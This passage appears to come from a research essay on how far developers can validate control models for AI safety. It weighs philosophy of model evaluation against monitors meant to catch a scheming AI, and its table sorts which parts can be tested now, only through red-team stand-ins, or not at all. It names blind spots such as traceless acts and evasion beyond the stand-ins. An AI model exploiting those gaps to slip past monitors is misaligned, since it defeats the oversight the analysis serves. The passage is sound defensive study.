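Much of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some modellers called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that models could only be invalidated. A developer who uses "validation" to mean comparing a model with new data is making a much weaker claim than the one Oreskes and colleagues rejected, as long as the developer doesn't present a good result as proof that the model is true.

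A more constructive reply is Parker's (2020) view, in *Model Evaluation*, that people should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Choosing between two monitors, for example, requires only a correct ranking, and an error that affects both equally would not change the choice. Stand-ins for a scheming AI may be good enough for that, unless one monitor is specially suited to the stand-ins' behavior.

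Deterrence is a more demanding purpose. With the 20% threshold from the first example, the measured 64.8% could overstate the rate for a scheming AI threefold and still be high enough to deter it. With a 50% threshold, overstating the rate by a third would be too much. The developer can state how wrong its stand-ins may be before the decision changes, which is more useful than claiming they are realistic. But the developer can't observe the AI's gains and losses, so it can't establish which margin applies.

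Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose doesn't remove Duhem's problem either. In a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) says the obstacles include limited observations of the target system and the difficulty of assessing parts of a model in isolation. Both obstacles are less severe for some parts of a control model than for others.

### What developers can test now

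| Component of the control model | Testable? | Evidence, and its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of ordinary work | Now | Planted test cases, placed using a list of activity that doesn't come from the monitor |
| False-alarm rate | Now | The monitor's flags on ordinary work, with a sample checked for real misbehaviour |
| Accuracy of agents' records | Now, in part | Comparison with logs that agents can't change; acts that leave no trace in either stay hidden |
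| Time from a flag to a response | Now | Time stamps from planted cases and incidents |
| Flag and confirmation rates for sabotage | Only through stand-ins | Fresh red teams and planted cases; the rates apply to attacks like theirs |
| Effect of greater ability on the catch rate | Only through stand-ins | Attacks by successive models, if none of them holds back |
| Uncaught attempts before the first catch | Only through stand-ins | Repeated attempts by one attacker, or by several that can coordinate |
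| Whether a scheming AI would evade the safeguards better than the stand-ins | Not at all | There is no known scheming AI to compare them with |
| How often a scheming AI would attempt sabotage | Not at all | An incident can refute a claim of "never", but a clean record can't establish a rate |
| When and where it would strike, and what it would gain or lose | Not at all | Instructed attackers reveal only how they choose under their own instructions and incentives |
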